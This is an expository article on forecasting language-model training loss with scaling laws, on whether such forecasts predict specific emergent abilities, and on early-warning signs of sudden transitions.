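Even a well-established similarity between two networks' representations would not be enough to forecast an answer. Both networks may represent a photograph of a small dog as close to several photographs of cats, yet one may classify it as a dog and the other as a cat. Kwok and colleagues also found differences between the representations of networks with no barrier between them, and note that such networks can differ on individual examples.

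## How far ahead training loss can be forecast

Training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with nearly the same loss, even where the resulting models give different answers. A developer can therefore try to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it, by training smaller models and extending the trend in their losses.

### The standard formula

A language model's loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. Most forecasts use the formula

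L(p, t) = L₀ + A/p^ν + B/t^μ

Here p is the number of weights, or parameters, and t is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "My sister works as a". A/p^ν is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/t^μ is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents ν and μ set how fast they shrink. With μ = 0.3, ten times as much data halves the data term. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. The difference L − L₀ is called the reducible loss.

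Training takes about 6pt arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a bigger model has to learn from less text. The loss is lowest when

νA/p^ν = μB/t^μ

If p is any larger, the data term rises faster than the size term falls. Solving for p and t shows how each should grow with the available compute C:

p ∝ C^(μ/(μ+ν)) and t ∝ C^(ν/(μ+ν))

A model with this balance is "compute-optimal".

### Why two groups gave different advice

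In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, each as compute to a power near 0.5. With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's rule gives a model ten times larger and ten times as much text, with about 20 tokens per weight. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule trained their large models on too little text, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

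Much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group left embeddings out of their count of weights. Embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song estimate that a model with N other weights has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) weights in its embeddings. Embeddings therefore make up about 3% of all weights when N is 1.58 billion, but more than 99% when N is 790, near the bottom of Kaplan's range. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate results for 20 models across this range, counted the weights in Kaplan's way, and obtained an exponent close to 0.73. Porian and colleagues also blamed the way Kaplan's group had tuned its training settings, which suited some model sizes better than others.

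Both groups could describe the loss well and still disagree about the best size, because the loss changes very little near its minimum. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the two terms are equal. Doubling the size and halving the data then multiplies the reducible loss by (2^(−0.3) + 2^0.3)/2, or only about 1.02. The loss is therefore easier to forecast than the best split of compute between size and data.

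### One curve for models of different sizes

The same formula explains a regularity in how loss falls during training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the loss curves of compute-optimal models of different sizes. They subtracted L₀ from each curve, divided the result by that run's final reducible loss so that every curve ends at 1, and plotted it against x, the fraction of training completed. The rescaled curves fell almost exactly on top of one another, which they call scaling collapse.

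To see why, let t* be the number of tokens a model has seen by the end of training. Compute-optimal balance means that B/t*^μ = rA/p^ν, where r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of training, the model has seen xt* tokens, so the data term is x^(−μ) times its final value. The rescaled loss is

(r x^(−μ) A/p^ν + A/p^ν) / (r A/p^ν + A/p^ν) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The model size p has cancelled out. With r = 1 and μ = 0.3, the value at x = 0.5 is (2^0.3 + 1)/2, or about 1.12. A model of any size therefore has about 12% more reducible loss halfway through training than at the end, and about 50% more a tenth of the way through.

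The cancellation fails if the amount of data grows at the wrong rate. When Qiu and colleagues gave larger chess-playing models more data than the balance requires, their rescaled curves dropped below those of the smaller ones. The collapse also failed for some simple networks when all widths were trained with the same learning rate, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. A mismatch between curves can reveal a badly chosen setting that doesn't show up in the final loss.

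This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. In practice, engineers usually lower the rate towards zero, which makes the loss drop late in training and changes the shape of the curve. The curves still collapse, and Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of noise. Random batches keep the weights jittering, which adds about ηS/4 to the loss, where η is the learning rate and S is the total variance of the slopes across batches. In their measurements, the ratio of S to the reducible loss depended on x but hardly on model size. Lowering the learning rate therefore changes the curves for models of all sizes by nearly the same factor. Like the central flow, this model includes only the average effect of the jittering.

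### Agreement below the seed noise

The curves agreed even more closely when the learning rate fell during training. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of models of different sizes differed by less than the reducible loss of a single model size varied between random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

It can happen because the method divides each curve by that run's own final loss. If an unlucky run is 1% above average near the end and still 1% above at the end, the division removes the excess. Let s be the typical relative deviation at both moments and ρ the correlation between them. The typical deviation of the rescaled curve is then

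s√(2(1 − ρ))

This is smaller than s whenever ρ is above one half. With ρ = 0.9, it is 0.45s. Late in training, a low learning rate adds little new noise, so the correlation is high.

Nobody knows a run's final loss until the run ends. Supercollapse makes the shape of the loss curve very predictable, but seed noise still limits how accurately anyone can forecast its height.

The transformers in these experiments had about 10 to 80 million weights and learned to predict chess moves or small computer-generated images. Qiu and colleagues also tested simpler networks on an artificial task. None of the models learned from ordinary text.

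### Collapse in larger language models

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. They found that the curves collapse if models of all sizes have the same ratio of tokens to weights, the same learning-rate schedule and the same value of what they call the timescale. The training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the effect of old updates fades. The timescale is the fraction of the run this fading takes. For example, if it takes 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, the timescale is 0.1.

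The loss curves of models trained on 80 tokens per weight collapsed tightly. At 20 tokens per weight, the curves differed slightly early in training, which the group attributes to different warm-up periods. At 234, the larger models' curves diverged late in training because their loss on the training data fell more than expected, although their loss on new text fell as expected. The published curves of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, do not collapse because its models differ in both timescale and tokens per weight.

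These results are not directly comparable with Qiu's. Bergsma and colleagues divided by the final loss without subtracting L₀, because this aligned their curves best. Keeping L₀ makes differences between curves look smaller. If L₀ is 1.7 and the reducible loss is 0.5, a 10% difference in reducible loss is only about 2% of the total loss.

The curves were still accurate enough to help find a fault. In a run with 1.8 billion weights, the training loss visibly rose only after 90% of training. By comparing its curve with that of a 500-million-weight model, the team found that the trouble had begun near 60%, just when they had restarted the job on a different allocation of computers. They traced it to a numerical error that appeared only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the reference curve closely.

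Comparing a partial run with a reference curve also gives a forecast of the final loss. If the reference model's loss at 30% of training was 1.3 times its final value, and a larger model has a loss of 2.6 at the same stage, the forecast is 2.6/1.3 = 2.0. Bergsma and colleagues align a whole stretch of the curve rather than a single point. They used the method to choose a weight-decay setting, which controls how fast AdamW shrinks the weights. The setting chosen after 30% of training was almost as good as the best one for a model with 1.7 billion weights, as was the setting chosen after 10% for a model with 3.3 billion. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the smaller model.

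A general-purpose language model can make this sort of forecast too. In one example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was given the first 20% of a run's loss curve, along with the settings and code. Its average error on the later losses was 0.045, against 1.24 for a forecast that repeated the last observed value. With only the curve, its error was 0.58. The example covers a single run of a one-layer model, but it suggests that a forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on knowing the planned settings.

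### Forecasts from very small models

Forecasting from a partial run requires starting the large run. Fitting the formula to tiny models takes less compute, but many researchers consider such fits unreliable below about 100 million weights. Lourie and colleagues attribute this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested it at 268 million. At each scale they searched at random through hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

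With 4 settings per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the law was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clear, but its forecasts for larger models were poor. The forecasts became accurate only with 256 settings.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million weights and 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If a shallow search makes small models look worse than they are, the fitted curve will tend to be too steep and the forecast loss for large models too low.

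Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted weights in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the forecast's squared error on the test by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

Small models take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

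### Uncertainty about the irreducible loss

Going from 34 million weights to 268 million multiplies the model's size by 8 and the compute by about 60. Lourie and colleagues warn against extrapolating much further. When they fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but gave very different values for L₀.

Two invented laws show how this happens. Both describe runs between C = 1 and C = 100, where C is compute measured in multiples of the smallest run.

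| C | 1.5 + 2C^(−0.1) | 1.8 + 1.7C^(−0.124) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

Within the range of the data, the laws never differ by much more than 0.01, which noise between seeds could easily hide. At 100 times the largest run, they are about 0.05 apart, and at 10,000 times, about 0.1. The gap cannot exceed 0.3, the difference between their values of L₀, however far the forecast goes. The gap grows slowly from the start, unlike the error in a chaotic system.

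A small error can still reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in whether the normalisation layers, which rescale the internal numbers, come before or after each main operation. The design with normalisation before did better at every scale where the data were reliable. It also stayed ahead in the fitted curves when both designs shared one L₀, but when each had its own L₀, the curves crossed and the other design eventually appeared to win.

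Leaving L₀ out is worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law without it predicted a loss 0.5 too low for a model with 12 billion weights.

### Forecasts made before the run

Most tests so far have used finished runs that researchers left out when fitting the formula. A forecast published in advance is stronger evidence, because nobody can adjust the formula afterwards to match the result. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

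Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its training recipes and models, has since provided a more precise example. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the Delphi series, the team registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in the series before the result was known. That model has 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 1/300 as much compute as the run itself.

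Stating an error as a percentage of the total loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, since much of the loss is irreducible. Suppose the final loss was 2.25, the irreducible loss L₀ was 1.7, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15), the rate when both exponents are 0.3. Over a 300-fold increase in compute, the loss would fall by about 0.74. An error of 0.2% is 0.0045, or less than 1% of that fall. A forecast of no improvement would have been wrong by 33%, so the result is impressive even by this stricter standard. However, the run took about 10²³ operations, roughly a third of what GPT-3 needed in 2020, so it is weak evidence about today's largest models.

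Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 16 billion of 129 billion. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, which is a better result but still a forecasting error. The case is stronger evidence that outsiders can check such forecasts than that the forecasts are precise.

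The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-collision data, using runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. For comparison, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted a power law to Hoffmann's runs on models with up to 4 billion weights and missed the loss of 24 larger ones by an average of 1.3%. A more flexible curve reduced this to 0.8%.

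These successes may not be typical. A laboratory can keep quiet about a forecast that fails, unless it published the forecast first.

### Changes that break a forecast

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) points out that a forecast typically requires the small and large models to share an architecture and a distribution of training text. A different distribution of text can change every constant in the formula, including L₀, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. A new architecture can change A and ν, and a forecaster would need new small runs to measure the change.

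Even with the same text and architecture, a forecast can fail if the small runs are too alike. Suppose that every run uses k tokens per weight, so that t = kp, and that ν = μ. The formula becomes

L = L₀ + (A + B/k^μ)/p^ν

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. Many pairs of A and B fit the runs equally well but give different forecasts for a model with another ratio. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested such fits on models with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in those models' loss on average, and an older formula from Kaplan's group explained 50%. The paper attributes the older formula's extra error mainly to bias, so better data alone may not fix it.

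Hoffmann's formula may be too simple, because it adds the effects of model size and data separately. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained about 1,000 models and added a term that depends on both. *Skaling* (2026) tested another revised law on runs from the same project. Within the range of the fitted runs, this law cut the error of Hoffmann's formula almost by half. Far outside that range, the improvement depended on which runs were used for fitting. It was only about 6% with the full set, but more than sixfold with a smaller, L-shaped selection.

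Running out of fresh text causes a different failure. A large model that sees the same text repeatedly can memorise it and get worse on new text, whereas the formula implies that a larger model always has a lower loss. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, found this overfitting when they held the data fixed and increased the number of passes and weights. With weight decay 30 times stronger than usual, the loss again fell along a power law as models grew. Someone who knew only how models train on fresh text would have predicted neither the overfitting nor the effect of stronger weight decay.

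Large runs can also go wrong in ways that no small run showed. Most of Marin's recipe for a model with 8 billion weights also worked for one with 32 billion, but the larger model's loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the run midway. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the loss then returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. The accuracy of the original forecast therefore depended on engineers noticing the problem and fixing it.

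The same model had more trouble in the final stage of training, when the team lowered the learning rate and switched to higher-quality text. The method used to shuffle the training data caused a shift in the training loss, so the team had to replace that method and rerun the stage.

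## Whether forecasts of loss extend to particular abilities

A developer who can forecast a large model's loss still doesn't know whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or write a working program. Predicting that requires a second forecast, from the loss to the ability, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can make such forecasts.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

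Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3's sudden success at three-digit addition fits their definition. The 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 such abilities, according to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

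Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. A typical test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Its score is then p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
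| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each row adds 0.15 to the accuracy per token. The first increase would barely show on a test of 100 questions, while the last raises the score from 0.11 to 0.60. A graph of the score against model size would show a long flat stretch and then a leap, even though the model had improved steadily.

Researchers can also use this argument to forecast the leap. If ℓ is the loss on each token of the answer, then p = e^(−ℓ) and the score is e^(−10ℓ). They can measure ℓ in small models, extend the trend to larger models and convert the result into a score. An error of 0.01 in ℓ changes the predicted score by only about 10% of its value.

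This explains how a smooth improvement can look abrupt, but it assumes that p rises smoothly. If p jumps, a more lenient scoring rule won't remove the jump. The tokens of an answer also may not be independent, because a model that has learned to carry digits may get a whole sum right, while one that hasn't gets several digits wrong together. The jump in the score still matters to users, who have little use for a sum with only eight of its ten digits correct.

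According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's group accepted that some jumps might be real. The 2025 survey lists four candidates: modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. All four improved sharply even when partly correct answers earned partial credit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) cite Schaeffer's estimate that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, remain emergent.

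Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They replaced the right-or-wrong score with the probability the model gave the correct choice, and then with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. Both measures still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that the group therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a forecast of loss would be enough to predict when an ability would appear, if forecasters already knew the threshold.

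### How many abilities follow a simple trend

A few famous jumps don't show how common the problem is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and checked how many followed the formula

y = a e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score on a task, x is the model's loss on validation text kept out of training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. Researchers call this linear scaling because plotting y against e^(cx) gives a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted this pattern closely. On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

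The choice of validation text also mattered. Comparing models trained on different collections of text requires measuring their loss on the same text. When that text was ordinary web pages, models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve of score against loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. When it was computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much better even at a higher loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection seemed better.

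Lourie and colleagues then compared the results with those of another research group on ten tasks both had used. The trends clearly differed on three of the ten. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

The 39% figure probably reflects how researchers run the tests as much as the abilities themselves. One group's data showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only because the group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the other group's data, which covered a wider range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the conditions, but that the trend frequently fails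 when they compare models built in different ways. Still, a forecaster who assumed linear scaling for a task picked at random from the 46 would have been wrong more often than not.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this hides an important cause of sudden jumps in ability, so they trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seeds.

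In their main experiment, the group trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At the smallest sizes, none could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) per layer. From then on, the runs' scores fell into two clusters, with few in between. As the models grew further, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs.

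A gradual change in the odds of success can look like a jump in scores. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in a straight line from 9% to 81%, but a researcher who trains one model per size sees only scores of zero or 90%. The first success is most likely to come at the third size, with a probability of 32%, but it comes at the second size 27% of the time and at the fourth 22% of the time. There is also a 41% chance that at least one model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

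Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in real runs. They plotted scores on a counting task against model size, using a single seed number for each curve. One seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line. As models got wider, the share of runs that succeeded on this task first fell and then rose, although the successful runs kept improving. A larger model can therefore be less likely to succeed than a smaller one.

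The clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. The group also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as the model improves, and the addition runs still formed two clusters.

To test larger models without training them from scratch many times, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this up to 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because the model did not reply in the required format. With 10%, some runs scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached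 that level in every run with 10%.

The loss on MMLU questions split into clusters too, but the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak. Even a perfect forecast of a run's training loss would therefore not have predicted which cluster it would join. The experiment only roughly imitates full training, since all the runs shared most of their starting weights. Also, the main split was over whether the models had learned the answer format, which is a modest ability.

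A third experiment concerned English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A cruder rule, moving whichever auxiliary verb comes first, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, so models that had learned either rule did equally well on similar sentences and differed only on sentences where the rules disagree. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored zero.

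This is a real case of the cow on the beach. In this experiment, the larger models differed from one another more sharply than the smaller ones did. A forecaster could at best predict the odds of each rule, and would need many runs to do so. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from ten seeds is typically off by 16 percentage points.

### What changes when an ability appears

Zhao and colleagues compared models mainly at the end of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training.

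One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model had to put 9 next. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. The point in training when models learned the task varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the jump.

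Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the models had suddenly learned where to look in the text. Each attention head gives every token a set of weights over the tokens before it, which determine how much information it takes from each. The group tested the idea by patching, which means copying part of one model's internal activity into another:

1. They took the first saved copy that solved the task and the copy just before it, which did not.
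2. They gave the later copy the prompt and recorded the attention weights of each head.
3. They gave the earlier copy the same prompt, but forced one of its heads to use the later copy's attention weights. They left everything else alone and noted how much the probability of the right token rose.
4. After repeating this for every head, they patched the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

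The earlier copy then recovered most of the missing probability. For the repeated sequence, two of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied, and the task required both. Patching also worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

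This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because changing the attention weights changed the result. But the group picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to judge them, so the recovery might be smaller on a new prompt. Each main test also used a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the copying task on the largest models, the ability appeared at different times depending on the prompt. The sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The abilities tested are simple, and nobody knows whether the result holds for harder abilities or for models with more than a billion weights.

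The loss curve can stay smooth even when a model learns abilities suddenly in this way, because any one ability has so little effect on the average loss. Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for Michaud and colleagues' earlier proposal that the smooth curve is the sum of many such jumps.

Their experiments with artificial data suggest why nobody sees such a jump coming. They trained small transformers on rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The rule was always the same, but the longer the rows, the longer the models went without visible progress. With rows of 512 cells, the models learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the group nudged the attention weights towards the right three cells, learning began after about 100 steps, whatever the row length. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model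 is far from acquiring an ability, because the model may lack only one attention pattern.

### Forecasts that have worked

However, several forecasts of particular abilities have succeeded. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, without training any models themselves. The scores were so closely correlated that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation, and a single number captured nearly 80%.

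If S stands for a model's three numbers, C for its training compute and y for its score on some new task, their method rests on two relations:

S ≈ θ ln C + ν

y ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others, but β and α depend only on the task. All families therefore lie on the same S-shaped curve for a given task, so researchers can fit the curve to dozens of models rather than the three to five in a typical family.

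Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would rise sharply. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The predictions for the four tasks remained accurate.

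These smooth curves do not contradict the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because a curve through dozens of models resembles an average over seeds, which also changes gradually. A more serious limitation is that S was calculated from each strong model's own scores on the standard tests, so the forecasts predicted one set of scores from another after training. To make a forecast before training, a developer would also have to predict S from the planned compute, using earlier models of the same family. *Prescriptive Scaling* also cites other researchers' warning that training models on the tasks in question can make their scores look more predictable than they are.

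Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs on 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu uses the run's accuracy on the task during the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then predicts the accuracy for the remaining 80%, with a range of uncertainty.

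NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which fit an S-shaped curve between loss and accuracy for each task. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss, which favoured them in the comparison. NeuNeu also did better on 13 tasks left out of its training, and on models with up to 12 billion weights, although it had trained on data from none above 1 billion. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the true results. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible network with the record of past accuracy, and the rest came from the individual token probabilities.

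The average error hides large differences between tasks. The error was about 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, where NeuNeu did slightly worse than one of the rival methods. The average can also hide a missed jump in a single task. If NeuNeu failed to predict a 50-point jump in one task halfway through the forecast period, its average error would rise by only 25/66, or about 0.4 points. All 66 tasks have a fixed set of answers to choose from, so the results may not apply to tasks that involve writing text or code.

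A third finding links abilities to loss directly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to compare the loss on general text, x, with the loss on the correct answers to test questions, z. They found that

z ≈ K(x − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text can reach on each. Changing the training text moved the curve a great deal. Changing the model's size, its training settings or even its basic design hardly moved it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that two models trained on the same text to a similar loss will perform much alike on the tests. In their work on small models, Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and point out that it can hold even when nobody can say in advance what the shared abilities will be.

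The measurements don't establish that models with equal loss have equal abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the right answers, not the share of questions answered correctly. One of their models never beat random guessing on a hard set of science questions, yet its loss on those questions fit the formula as well as its loss on other tests did. Their main results also average over nine tests, which would obscure a difference between models on any one test. The grammar experiment gives reason for caution, since its runs had the same training data and the same success on familiar sentences but followed different rules. Perhaps models with equal loss have equal odds of acquiring an ability. To test this, researchers could train two different designs to the same loss, using many random seeds for each, and compare how often each design acquires the ability.

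### Abilities that no earlier model has shown

Forecasting an ability is hardest when no existing model has it, which is also when a warning would be most useful. The methods differ in what they need beforehand:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Can it forecast an ability no earlier model has shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the accuracy per token | Small models that improve steadily on parts of the answer | Yes, if partial progress is visible |
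| Observational scaling laws | Scores on standard tests, and some models already above chance on the new task | No |
| NeuNeu | The first fifth of the run, including its accuracy on the task | Not shown by its average error |
| Matching models by loss | A finished model with the same training text and loss | No |

Even a few early successes may not be enough for a reliable forecast. Suppose that one model answers 1 question right on a 100-question test and another, with twice the compute, answers 2 right. If the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a score of 50% requires about 46 times the second model's compute. If the second model had answered one more question right, the estimate would fall to about 9 times. If both had scored zero, no estimate would be possible. A longer test or a measure that detects partial progress reduces this uncertainty.

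Researchers can also look for abilities that are close to appearing. Snell and others, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that some models show an emergent ability at a smaller size after fine-tuning on the task. A developer could therefore fine-tune today's model to learn what the next one might do without fine-tuning. But someone first has to think of the ability and write a test for it, and nobody had done so for many of the uses that AI Dungeon players found for GPT-3.

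If no score shows progress toward an ability, the remaining option is to look inside the model for a change that comes before the ability appears. Howe (2026) did this with small language models in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

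## Whether sudden changes give warning

Howe's method depends on knowing which internal change comes before an ability. Ecologists and climate scientists have long used a warning sign that doesn't require such knowledge. As a system approaches certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they can detect it in ordinary measurements while the system still looks normal.

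### Slower recovery near a threshold

Suppose that noise keeps knocking a system away from its resting state. Let x be its displacement, k the rate at which it recovers and σ the strength of the noise:

dx = −kx dt + σ dW

Here dW is a random kick during the short time dt. The noise adds σ²dt to the variance of x, while recovery removes 2k dt times the variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/2k. The correlation between values of x one time unit apart is e^(−k). If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

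In *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) apply this to the standard model of a tipping point, dx/dt = a − x² plus noise. When a is positive, the model has a stable state at √a and an unstable one at −√a. The two merge and vanish when a reaches zero. The recovery rate near the stable state is 2√a, the size of the slope of a − x² there.

| Distance to the threshold, a | Recovery rate, k | Variance, relative to the start | Correlation over one time unit |
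|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

The clearest warning signs come late. The variance has risen only 2.5-fold when the system is 84% of the way to the threshold, and tenfold when it is 99% of the way.

Warning signs are harder to see if the measured quantity also includes fluctuations unrelated to the threshold. Suppose these fluctuations contribute 9 units of variance throughout, while the part of the system that is about to tip contributes 1 unit at the start. If that part's variance rises tenfold, the total rises only from 10 to 19. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that an observer who overlooks the extra fluctuations will think the threshold is further away than it is. They conclude that a lack of warning signs doesn't rule out an approaching transition.

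### Jumps that need not give this warning

Some sudden changes involve no loss of stability. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes two such cases. A rare, large fluctuation can push a system out of its state even though k has not fallen, and a system can also tip because outside conditions change faster than it can adjust.

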